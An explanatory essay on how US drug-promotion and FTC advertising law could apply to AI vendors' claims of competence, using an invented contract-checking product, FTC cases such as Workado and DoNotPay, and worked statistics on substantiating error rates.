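# What pharmaceutical promotion law suggests about regulating AI claims of competence

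## How drug promotion is regulated and what counts as a claim

Pharmaceutical promotion law is the set of United States statutes, regulations and agency guidance that controls what a drug company may tell doctors and patients about its medicines. For prescription drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, enforces most of it. Companies may advertise to the public as well as to doctors, but they must have evidence for their claims, present risks in depth comparable to benefits, and promote only uses the FDA has approved.

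Companies' claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems resemble drug companies' claims in that buyers can rarely check them before relying on the product. A patient can't tell by looking at a pill whether it works, and a shopkeeper can't tell from a demonstration whether a program that reads contracts will miss a damaging clause. But drug promotion rules depend on an agency's earlier decision about the drug itself, while most AI systems go on sale without any agency having examined them. That difference matters a good deal to whether drug promotion law can serve as a model for AI.

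### Approval, label, promotion

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works for a specific use, called an indication. *Rx Drug Promotion and the Clear, Conspicuous, and Neutral Final Rule* (Boyle, 2024), a talk by a lawyer in the FDA's drug promotion office, uses the example of an imaginary tablet called Arbitraer, whose indication is seasonal allergy symptoms in adults. If Arbitraer were real, its maker would need substantial evidence of efficacy "for the marketed indication" (FDA, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*). Evidence that it relieves seasonal allergy symptoms in adults would not support a claim that it works in children or treats asthma.

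If the evidence is good enough, the FDA approves the drug together with its label. The label is a full document that sets out the indication, the patients the drug suits, the dose, the side effects and the contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it). Promotion then has to stay within that document. Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, lists consistency with the label first among the requirements for advertising to the public. Under FDA's regulation, *Prescription Drug Advertising* (21 CFR 202.1), an advertisement "shall not recommend or suggest any use that is not in the labeling", so hinting at such a use is prohibited too. A company that calls its drug an antibacterial agent must also name the types of infection and microorganism against which the drug works, as specifically as the label does.

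The FDA does not approve drug advertisements, although Boyle notes that many people think it does. The company sends the agency its promotional materials when it first uses them, along with the current prescribing information, and may ask for comments on a television or radio advertisement beforehand. If the FDA objects, it sends a letter. This light procedure is possible because the FDA has already decided whether the drug works and for whom before an advertisement appears, so the reviewer mostly has to compare the advertisement with the prescribing information.

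Some messages are exempt from most of these duties because they make no claim. A company may run a "reminder" advertisement that gives a drug's name, and optionally its price, without mentioning side effects, as long as it leaves out the indication, the dose and any other representation about the product. Drugs with a boxed warning, the label's notice of a serious hazard, generally can't be advertised this way. A company may also discuss a disease without mentioning or hinting at a drug. Once it connects the drug's name to its use, it must also disclose the risks. The medium makes little difference. Courts have interpreted the statutory word "labeling" to include brochures, emails, slide decks, websites and social media posts, according to Chambers, and the FDA generally expects press releases about approved drugs to meet the same standards.

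### How Congress built the chain

Congress regulated what drug labels said before it required proof that drugs were safe or effective. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 forbade false or misleading labels but, as FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* explains, required no approval before sale. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *United States v. Johnson* (1911), in which prosecutors had charged a man with shipping bottles whose labels he knew falsely implied a cure for cancer. Justice Holmes, writing for the majority over three dissents, held that the Act covered false statements about what a drug was but not about what it would do, since Congress was unlikely to have made sellers answerable for "mistaken praise". In 1912 Congress passed the Sherley Amendment, which covered false therapeutic claims but required the government to prove that the seller intended to defraud,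 and the government lost several cases against egregious products. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid form of a sulfa drug in a solvent related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* describes the resulting statute, which prohibited false therapeutic claims outright and made manufacturers prove safety before sale. Congress added a requirement to prove efficacy in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of newborns abroad.

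The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that has studied the FDA as a precedent for AI, reads this history as a warning. In its account, Congress added power over products because power over claims had not adequately protected the public. The history supports that reading, but the early controls on claims were weak. *Johnson* let sellers lie about efficacy, and the Sherley Amendment prohibited such lies only if somebody proved intent to defraud. Nobody in that period tried a strong rule on claims without a rule on products, so the record can't show how well that would have worked.

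The law covers false statements about what an AI product does, and the government need not prove intent, so an AI vendor today is more legally exposed than a patent-medicine seller was in 1912. But outside a few fields, the vendor can start selling without proving anything to an agency, which drug companies have not been able to do since 1938.

### Two agencies

In 1938 a separate law gave the power to police drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that acts against deceptive advertising of most goods. FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* records that the 1962 amendments moved prescription drug advertising to the FDA. The FTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the FDA, signed in 1971, set the present division. The FDA regulates the labeling of all drugs and the advertising of prescription drugs, and the FTC regulates the advertising of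 other pharmacy products. For a cold remedy sold without a prescription, the FDA therefore regulates the box and the FTC regulates the television commercial.

AI products fall mostly under the FTC's authority, except for some medical systems that the FDA oversees as devices. In August 2026, for instance, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about "Active Listening," a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered.

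FTC staff guidance for sellers of health products sums up the law in two principles: advertising must be truthful and not misleading, and advertisers must have adequate support for their objective claims before publishing them. The same principles apply to vitamins, phone apps and over-the-counter drugs, and the agency doesn't approve health claims in advance. An FDA reviewer checks whether a claim fits the label, but an FTC lawyer has no label to check against and must work out what the claim means and what evidence the seller had for it. That takes more work per advertisement, and the FTC is much smaller. The AI Now Institute gives the FTC's total budget as $430 million in 2023 and the FDA's as $7.2 billion in 2024, though the FDA's budget also covers oversight of food, devices and much else.

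### The contract checker

It helps to have one AI product on which to try these rules. The contract checker is invented. No company sells it, and its figures are made up. It is a program that reads a contract and flags clauses that could hurt the person about to sign. Its vendor advertises it with one line:

> Finds 99% of risky clauses, as reliably as a senior lawyer.

The vendor did test the checker, but only on supply contracts. The checker found 495 of the 500 risky clauses, which is where the 99% comes from, but it also wrongly flagged 600 of the 3,000 harmless ones, or 20%. Of its 1,095 flags, 495 (about 45%) pointed to a real problem, so a flagged clause was more likely to be harmless than risky.

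The vendor's 99% figure comes from a test. Whether the advertisement is lawful depends on what it claims, and it claims more than that test result.

### Express, implied and omitted claims

The FTC (1983) set out the governing definition of deception in a policy statement to Congress. An advertisement is deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if that representation or omission is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The test is what reasonable buyers understand, regardless of the seller's purpose, and nobody has to show that a particular customer believed the advertisement.

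An express claim is one stated outright, such as "Finds 99% of risky clauses." The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business wouldn't pay to publish a statement it thought buyers would ignore.

Implied claims take more interpretation. The staff guidance has many examples, most of them about food supplements. A brochure for a weight-loss product that shows doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of medical journals probably implies clinical proof, though no sentence in it mentions a trial. A supplement that "90% of cardiologists" take probably implies some benefit for the heart. An advertisement for infant formula prints a real chart from a pediatric journal, which shows that colicky babies cry less as they get older; next to the product, the chart implies that the formula did it. An AI vendor would be doing much the same if it printed a general-purpose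 model's exam results beside the name of a narrow product it had built on that model. (A general-purpose model is one sold for no single use and adaptable to many.)

The contract checker's advertisement implies at least one thing that the vendor has no basis for. It names no type of contract, so a buyer with a lease or an employment agreement will reasonably think it covers those. The FTC has dealt with a very similar case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed that accuracy for all types of text, but the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing and was right about 53 percent of the time on AI-generated text that wasn't academic. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.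 The comparison still holds, because both sellers took a figure for one kind of document and advertised it for all of them. An FDA reviewer would reach the same objection faster by applying the antibacterial rule, which would require the vendor to name the contracts just as a drug advertiser must name the infections.

The advertisement omits the 600 false alarms. Under the FTC statement, sellers needn't disclose everything buyers would find useful, only what is needed to keep the claim from misleading them. The drug regulation applies nearly the same test, since an advertisement fails it by omitting facts "material in the light of its representations". If the vendor had written only "finds 99% of risky clauses", it could argue, with some chance of success, that it had claimed nothing about false alarms. But it added "as reliably as a senior lawyer", which makes the omission hard to defend,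 because few clients would call a lawyer reliable if they raised the alarm over one harmless clause in five.

Regulators judge an advertisement as a whole. The FTC considers the "net impression" it leaves, including through the product's name, pictures and charts. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Similarly, under the drug regulation, true information in one part of an advertisement does not correct misleading information in another. A footnote reading "tested on supply contracts" would probably not correct a misleading claim about the contract checker. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

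A company isn't responsible for every foolish misreading of its advertising. The FTC's standard example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If the contract checker's vendor sold only to law firms, it could say that lawyers know how much contracts differ and would ask what the test covered. The vendor would have a much harder time defending the same sentence if it sold to shopkeepers.

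The FTC is also cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently bought goods that people can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lies about those loses repeat customers. The contract checker fits that exception poorly because a missed clause may do no damage for years, and a user who never learns of it will go on thinking the product works.

### Puffery, numbers and names

The FTC generally leaves alone puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and honest opinions whose source and limits buyers understand. Whether praise counts as puffery depends on context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC agreed that people use "miracle" loosely but found that, amid the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would make buyers more inclined to believe the antenna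 was better than others. Phrasing a claim as an opinion also doesn't protect the seller if the seller doesn't hold that opinion, or if buyers would reasonably understand it as implying a fact.

AI advertising includes cases all along the boundary between puffery and factual claims. "98 percent accurate" is clearly a factual claim, because someone can test the number and buyers will use it to compare products. Any dispute will be about what the percentage measures.

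The phrase "robot lawyer", which was behind the FTC's case against the legal-help service DoNotPay, is less clear-cut. A sensible customer wouldn't think the software is a qualified lawyer, but might well think it does a lawyer's work to something like a lawyer's standard, and that is a factual claim about performance.

"PhD-level" is the hardest of these phrases to classify. A vendor can say that it is a figure of speech, that doctorates differ enormously, and that nobody would know how to test it. But the phrase names a real qualification, and buyers could reasonably take it to mean either that the system answers exam questions as well as people with doctorates or, very differently, that it can do their jobs. Under the FTC's rule on double meanings, the vendor would be responsible for both readings if both are reasonable. Context would most likely decide, as it did with the antenna. The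 phrase may pass as enthusiasm in a chief executive's speech about the future, but beside a chart of test scores on a sales page, it reads as a summary of the chart.

The claim that the contract checker performs "as reliably as a senior lawyer" is factual, because one could test it by giving the same contracts to the program and to a group of senior lawyers and counting the errors of each. The vendor's figures include no measurements of lawyers' performance.

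Drug companies have less room for this sort of defense. The drug regulation treats as misleading any "representation or suggestion" outside the label that a drug is better, safer or useful in a broader range of patients than substantial evidence or clinical experience has shown. Section 202.1(a)(3) also bars companies from using a fanciful brand name in a way that implies a drug has some unique effectiveness or composition when it is a common substance whose limitations people would readily recognize under its ordinary name. A companion rule requires advertisements to put the ordinary, or "established," name beside the brand name wherever the brand name is featured, in letters at least half as large. FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information* lists a separate guidance document on the placement, size and prominence of product names.

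This obscure rule suits AI rather well. Many AI products consist of a widely available general-purpose model with instructions and an interface on top. If the contract checker were one of these, naming it "LexCertain" would do what section 202.1(a)(3) forbids: present a common ingredient as something special and hide a name that might help buyers recognize its weaknesses. An equivalent rule would put the model's name next to the brand. It would work less well than it does for drugs, because an established drug name refers to a fixed substance, while a developer may replace a model with a new version every few months. FTC law has no such naming rule, but the agency can challenge a misleading name based on the net impression it creates. The staff guidance gives the example of an ointment called "Arthricure", whose name implies that it cures arthritis.

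### Claims by the vendor and claims by the system

In all these examples a company chose the words, and whatever a patient reads or hears about a drug comes from a person. An AI system, however, produces statements of its own, including some about how good it is. Claims about competence can therefore reach a buyer from three sources.

The vendor makes claims in familiar ways, through advertisements, product names, demonstrations, and sales calls. Someone at the company can check them before they go out, and a regulator can collect them afterward.

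A system's output can also include claims about its own abilities. Suppose a user uploads a lease to the contract checker, asks whether it can handle leases, and gets the reply that it reviews all types of contract. No employee wrote that reply, and the next user might get a different one, but the person reading it sees a statement of fact about the product. The closest equivalent in the drug trade is a sales representative talking to a doctor, and the FTC's deception standard covers oral statements by sales staff. A vendor can argue that it hired no one and scripted nothing, but that defense is weaker than it sounds because the FTC looks at what the buyer understood, not what the seller intended.

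The last kind is the confidence a system attaches to a particular answer. The contract checker might mark a clause "risky, 95% confident", or call it "clearly" unenforceable, which conveys much the same thing. The 95% figure implies a general claim about the product, that when it reports 95% confidence it is right about 95 times in 100. The match between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration. If the checker had stamped "95%" on every flag it raised in the vendor's test, it would have been badly miscalibrated, since only 45% of those flags were right. Neither the advertisement nor a single flag would reveal this, because even a well-calibrated checker is wrong one time in twenty when it reports 95% confidence. A regulator would need a batch of flags with the correct answers beside them. A small batch would be enough here, since in twenty flags a well-calibrated checker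 would get about one wrong and this one about eleven.

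## The evidence a company must hold before it makes a claim

In law, substantiation is a company's duty to have evidence for a claim before making it. Drug makers and AI vendors both have this duty, but under different standards. The FDA's standard is high and much the same for every drug. The FTC's standard, which covers most AI products, depends on the claim and on how much harm would follow if it were wrong.

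### Substantial evidence

Section 202.1(e)(6)(i) of the FDA's advertising regulation sets "substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience" as the standard for any claim that goes beyond a drug's label. Section 202.1(e)(4)(ii) defines both terms for drugs that companies may sell without a new-drug application, and (e)(6)(i) applies those definitions to prescription drugs generally.

Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, which for a human drug means studies in people. Qualified experts must carry them out, and the results must let such experts conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug is safe and effective for the use in question. The definition uses the plural "investigations" but sets no minimum number. The alternative is substantial clinical experience, which is what doctors have learned from using a drug. The medical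 literature or other data must document that experience adequately, so grateful letters from patients would not qualify.

The regulation also lists many ways a company can misuse a good study. An advertisement is misleading if it implies that a study provides larger or more general experience with the drug than it does, or if it wrongly treats a finding of "no significant difference" as proof that two treatments are equivalent. It may be misleading if it quotes an average result and leaves out the range of variation around it. These provisions are probably more useful for AI than the definition itself, because a vendor often has some test result but misstates what it means.

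### A reasonable basis

The FTC set its own standard in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertising of a nonprescription treatment for minor burns and sunburn. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, the FTC reasoned that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product performs as advertised, so a manufacturer needs a "reasonable basis" for any performance claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review comment on the decision, explains that a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if it is true. The contract checker's vendor would therefore break the law by advertising that the tool finds 99% of risky clauses in leases without having tested it on any leases, even if the figure were correct.

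The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement why missing evidence counts as deception. When a company makes an objective claim, buyers assume it has grounds for the claim, and they would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A company without grounds has therefore misled buyers about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

The FTC weighs six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, to decide how much evidence a company needs for a reasonable basis: the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. There is no formula for combining them. A claim that a pen writes smoothly needs little support, while a claim that a pill prevents strokes needs a great deal, mostly because people could be harmed if it is false.

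The factors do not apply when a company says or implies that it has a particular kind of support for a claim, as with "tests prove" or "studies show." The company must then have at least that support. The contract checker's "99%" probably falls under this rule, because a reasonable buyer would assume that the figure came from a count rather than an impression.

A company must also have the evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC will sometimes consider evidence gathered later, for instance when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be. If later tests show that the claim was true, the agency will often take no action. Later tests may also help it assess the evidence the company already had. But a company can't make up for evidence it lacked by producing entirely new evidence once it is under investigation.

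A third phrase, "competent and reliable evidence", comes up often in AI cases. It appears in the orders that the FTC imposes on companies it has already accused, and each order defines it. A company under an order must meet that definition or face civil penalties, while other companies need a reasonable basis for their claims.

### When a claim needs a trial, and how many

In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied these standards to a company that sold pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 the company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on medical research, sponsoring over a hundred studies. The company advertised its products as able to treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

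The problem was that POM publicized its favorable results and left out the others. In one small study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank concentrated juice for a year, and the thickness of their artery walls, a sign of plaque, fell by up to 30%. It rose by 9% in the nine patients who drank none. Two larger randomized trials followed, with 73 and 289 people, and neither found a significant difference from placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning either trial, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009. In its study of erectile dysfunction, a validated fifteen-question measure found no significant effect (p = 0.72, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly three times in four). POM reported the result from an unvalidated single-question measure, which came close to significance (p = 0.058).

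Judge Srinivasan distinguished two kinds of claim. An efficacy claim states that a product works, without suggesting scientific proof, and needs a reasonable basis under the Pfizer factors. An establishment claim suggests that science has shown the product to work. If such a claim names a particular kind of proof, the company must have that proof. If it invokes science only in general terms, with "medically proven" or a picture of a laboratory, the company needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. Softening words don't help much. POM had called some of its studies "promising," "initial" or "preliminary," and the FTC found that these adjectives put a positive spin on the research instead of qualifying it. The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI vendor that writes "early results show" above an impressive chart.

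Cardiologists and urologists testified that experts would require POM's claims to be supported by randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to the product or a placebo. The court accepted this because POM had claimed cause and effect, and patients can get better or worse for other reasons. The men in POM's prostate study had all had surgery, radiation or cryotherapy, and the study had no control group, so the apparent slowing of their tumors might have come from the earlier treatment. The FTC had left open the possibility that weaker evidence would suffice for a claim that asserted no causal relationship.

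The FTC's order went further and required POM to have two randomized trials before making any future disease claim. The court upheld a requirement of one trial but struck out the blanket requirement of two on free speech grounds. Judge Srinivasan observed that more trials always give more certainty, but that a flat rule of two would keep truthful and useful information from the public even when a single large, well-run trial had convinced every expert in the field. The FTC's own experts had wanted two trials only for the heart disease claims. Most earlier rulings requiring two trials had concerned comparisons between painkillers, where pain is subjective and the difference between two drugs is hard to measure. The number of trials required therefore depends on what the company claims and how easily a single study could mislead.

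By this reasoning, most AI vendors don't need to run anything as elaborate as a drug trial. "Finds 99% of risky clauses" is a claim about how often a program gives the right answer. The clauses don't change while the program reads them, so the vendor needs a suitable sample of contracts and a reliable answer key, but no placebo. If the same vendor advertised that shopkeepers who use the checker end up in fewer lawsuits, it would be making a causal claim about people. Careful shopkeepers might be more likely to buy the checker and less likely to be sued anyway, so this claim would need a comparison group, for the same reasons that POM's did.

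### Workado, DoNotPay and Pieces

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate and told customers that it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. When the FTC announced its case against the company, the head of its consumer protection bureau said the product had done no better than a coin toss. The agency alleged that the 98 percent claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, any one of which would have been enough for a violation.

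That remark rests on the 53 percent accuracy found in independent testing. The press release describes this as accuracy on general-purpose content, but the FTC's analysis of the order describes it as accuracy on AI-written non-academic text. Those could be different measurements. A detector that labels everything "AI" would score 100 percent on a test set containing only AI-written text, yet it would be useless. Anyone who advertises or disputes an accuracy figure has to say what text was in the test set.

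Workado's order bars efficacy claims for its detectors unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, when it makes the claim. Timeliness matters because a detector tested on last year's chatbots may fail on this year's. Workado must also keep its evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. The posting requirement is unusual, because the FTC normally asks companies for evidence in private and the public seldom learns what they had. The FTC approved the final order 3–0, and at the time of the settlement each violation of such an order could cost up to $53,088.

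DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC (2025) charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer when generating documents and giving advice, and that it had not hired or retained attorneys to check the quality of the legal features. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

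The FTC's order against DoNotPay requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim that its service operates like a human lawyer or performs a professional service like a professional in the relevant field. In the proposed order, the FTC measured that evidence by "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields". One member of the public asked the agency to also require clear disclaimers about possible inaccuracies in the legal advice. The FTC declined, saying the evidence requirement would prevent a repeat of the original deception. That answer is reasonable where the deception was an overstated ability, but the requirement does less for a subscriber who reads no advertising and wants to know how often the advice is wrong.

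Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised rates below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for both "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. The Texas attorney general investigated under state consumer protection law and alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*).

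Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement imposed no financial penalty but requires the company to disclose more clearly how it measures performance and how its products could contribute to harm. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reported Pieces' response that the agreement concerned only its reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention safety. No court has decided who was right, but the advertised rate is precise enough to work out what evidence would support it.

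### Checking a rate of 1 in 100,000

If a vendor checks a random sample of its summaries and finds no severe errors, the sample must contain about 300,000 summaries before the vendor can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Call the true rate p and the number of checked summaries n. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The vendor wants n large enough that a product with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

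(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The vendor therefore needs about 3/p checked summaries with no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below p, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p is 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs about 300,000 summaries. One severe error raises that requirement sharply.

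| Severe errors found | Summaries the vendor must check |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |
| 3 | about 775,000 |

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had enough to draw a sample of 300,000, or about one in eighteen. Checking them would be harder. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the sample would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A sample of 10,000 would take far less time, and finding no severe errors in it would be useful, but that result supports only a claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the advertised rate.

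Reviewers miss things. If they caught only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries would support a rate of 2 in 100,000. A good product can also easily fail the test. One that made severe errors half as often as advertised would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 summaries without any. To be fairly sure of passing, a vendor needs a product with a much lower rate of severe errors than it advertises.

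### What the contract checker's test supports

The contract checker's 99% is far easier to check. Its vendor tested 500 risky clauses and the program found 495. If the vendor drew another 500 clauses from the same kinds of contract, it would probably get a slightly different number, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. A standard method for proportions near 100%, the Wilson interval, gives

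(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate (0.99), n is 500 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 98.6% plus or minus 0.95 points, or about 97.7% to 99.6%.

The range is less reassuring when counted in misses, because the program misses about one risky clause in 230 at the top and about one in 43 at the bottom. A company that quoted the average and hid the range could be in difficulty under the drug regulation. Under the FTC's approach, "99% of risky clauses in supply contracts, in a test of 500" would very likely pass, but "at least 99%" would not. By the rule of three, the smallest test that could support "at least 99%" is 300 risky clauses with no misses, and the vendor had five misses in 500.

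The interval also assumes that the 500 clauses are independent. If they all came from thirty contracts that two law firms drafted, the vendor would have tested something closer to two drafting styles than 500 separate problems, and the interval should be wider.

None of this shows how the checker performs on leases. The interval accounts for chance in which supply contracts were sampled, and a larger sample of supply contracts would only make it narrower. Workado's advertised and tested figures were 45 points apart, and sampling error doesn't produce gaps of that size. The drug regulation bars companies from implying more general experience than a study provides, and that rule fits both companies. To advertise the checker for leases and employment agreements, its vendor would have to test it on both.

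The claim "as reliably as a senior lawyer" needs a head-to-head test against lawyers working under the same conditions, which the vendor has never run. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay hadn't run such a test either. As in a drug trial, the test needs a control group, which here is the lawyers. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know whether a flag came from a lawyer or the program, and they shouldn't be the lawyers taking the test. The comparison also has to count false alarms as well as misses, since the program wrongly flagged 20% of harmless clauses and nobody knows how many a senior lawyer would flag.

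A small comparison could easily mislead. Suppose the vendor randomly divides 200 risky clauses between the program and the lawyers, and the program finds 90 of its 100 while the lawyers find 96 of theirs. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.10), so a marketing department might announce that the test found no significant difference between the program and a lawyer. But the program missed ten clauses and the lawyers missed four, and the data are consistent with a true gap of up to 13 percentage points. The drug regulation prohibits this misuse of "no significant difference". To support "as reliably as", the vendor should decide beforehand how large a gap it would still call equal, and then test enough clauses to rule out a larger one. If it allowed 2 points, and both sides really found 97% of risky clauses, it would need about 900 clauses for each side to have an 80%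 chance of ruling out a larger gap, counting only missed clauses.

### The objection from cost and missing protocols

An AI vendor could fairly object that AI companies, unlike drug companies, don't know what a proper trial looks like. Pieces made this point in its own defense, saying that no industry-wide system exists for classifying the risk of hallucinations in summaries of hospital stays, and that it had spent several years building one. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) independently found that structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries "remain limited". The team convened eight experts to adapt a method that rates each way a process can fail by how often it happens, how serious it is and how easily someone would detect it. If researchers were still working out such a method in 2026, a vendor in 2024 had no standard one to follow. Without an agreed meaning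 of "severe", 300,000 checks would give a very precise count of severe errors, but two hospitals might define those errors differently.

The vendor could add that testing on this scale is too expensive, particularly for a small company whose product changes every few months.

The Pfizer factors largely answer both complaints because they scale the evidence to the claim. They include the cost of the evidence and the benefit to buyers of hearing a truthful claim, so the FTC has no reason to demand hospital-grade evidence for a program that suggests recipes. A clause missed by the contract checker could put a shopkeeper out of business, which is a reason to require solid evidence. That evidence is fairly cheap to gather, since at three minutes a clause, one lawyer could review all 3,500 clauses in the vendor's test in about 175 hours. The test puts no patients at risk and doesn't take a year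 to produce results, and the vendor can run a new version of the program through the same contracts overnight.

POM also argued that trials were too onerous. Judge Srinivasan replied that a company for which a trial costs too much can make a smaller claim and disclose the limits of its evidence. The FTC had said more bluntly that POM needed trials because of the claims it had "chosen to make". Pieces likewise chose to advertise a rate of 1 in 100,000. A vendor in its position whose reviewers had found no severe errors in 10,000 summaries could say so, explain what it counted as severe, and add that the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The lack of an industry standard does not excuse omitting any of that, and if anything it gives the vendor more reason to publish its definition.

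The answer is weaker in other respects. One of the factors is the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable, and this works well only where those experts agree. In POM's case, the cardiologists and urologists could point to decades of practice. For an AI system that reads contracts, it isn't clear whose opinion counts, since lawyers know what a risky clause is and computer scientists know how to test software. DoNotPay's order has the same weakness because it refers to generally accepted standards. A vendor also can't simply rely on an existing benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, because the tasks may not resemble the work that buyers want done.

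The factors also conflict when the possible errors are most serious. Worse errors should require stronger evidence, but the worst errors are often rare, and rare errors cost the most to measure. A vendor might cut the cost by having a second program screen the summaries and send only suspicious ones to clinicians. It would then need evidence of how often that program misses a severe error, which brings back part of the original problem.

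Vendors can't learn much from the AI cases about how much testing is enough, either. Workado and DoNotPay both settled. The orders establish that evidence must match the claim and that having no test is unacceptable, which few people would have disputed. They don't specify how many contracts, what error rate or which lawyers an adequate test requires. In the POM case the FTC cited earlier settlements as precedent, and Judge Srinivasan gave them little weight because they came without litigation or any explanation of the agency's reasoning. The Workado and DoNotPay orders are limited as guidance for the same reason. A few litigated cases would help, as would FTC guidance with worked examples like the ones the agency gives supplement makers.

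A vendor can also easily avoid most of the duty by claiming less. The contract checker's vendor could delete its one-line advertisement and sell the program to the same shopkeepers under a plain name. It would still need some basis for the implied claim that the program can review contracts, but it would no longer need to know how many risky clauses the program misses. A drug company that cancelled all its advertising would still need substantial evidence, because the FDA requires it before the drug goes on sale.

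## Whether benchmark scores can serve as that evidence

AI vendors usually support claims of competence with benchmark scores. A score is good evidence for a claim about the test itself, such as "answered 90% of the questions in this set." Buyers mostly want to know how the product will do on their own work, and a score is evidence of that only if someone has compared the score with results in use.

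### How a score is produced

A benchmark's makers collect tasks and decide the correct answers. Someone else, often the vendor, chooses the instructions and settings and runs a model on the tasks. A program, a person or another AI model grades the model's answers, and the grades are combined into one score. Choices made at each step can change the score considerably.

The human score that a model has to beat also depends on whether it measures a group or an individual. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two people solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's annual competition. The human score of 100% is therefore a group score, and a typical member of the group could score much lower. If the contract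 checker's vendor ever ran its test against senior lawyers, it would have to choose between a panel's score and the average lawyer's. A panel of ten, credited with every clause that at least two of them spotted, would be much harder to match.

Some benchmarks have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they find more helpful, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. If R is a model's rating, the predicted chance that users prefer model A to model B is

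1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. The rating measures which reply people like, and people who can't read a lease may well vote for a confident misreading of one.

A score also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. Each risky clause that the contract checker missed lowered its score by 0.2 points, whether the clause concerned a small late fee or an unlimited personal guarantee. And most benchmarks don't involve real users. The model receives a complete, well-written question, and a grader reads the reply.

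### Laboratory results and surrogate endpoints

Drug regulators have long dealt with evidence that is real but one step removed from the patient, such as laboratory results. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish may fail in a person because the stomach destroys it or the required dose is poisonous. Under FDA's drug advertising regulation, *21 CFR Part 202*, an advertisement is misleading if it presents favorable animal or test-tube results in a way that suggests an unproven "clinical significance", meaning an effect that matters in patients.

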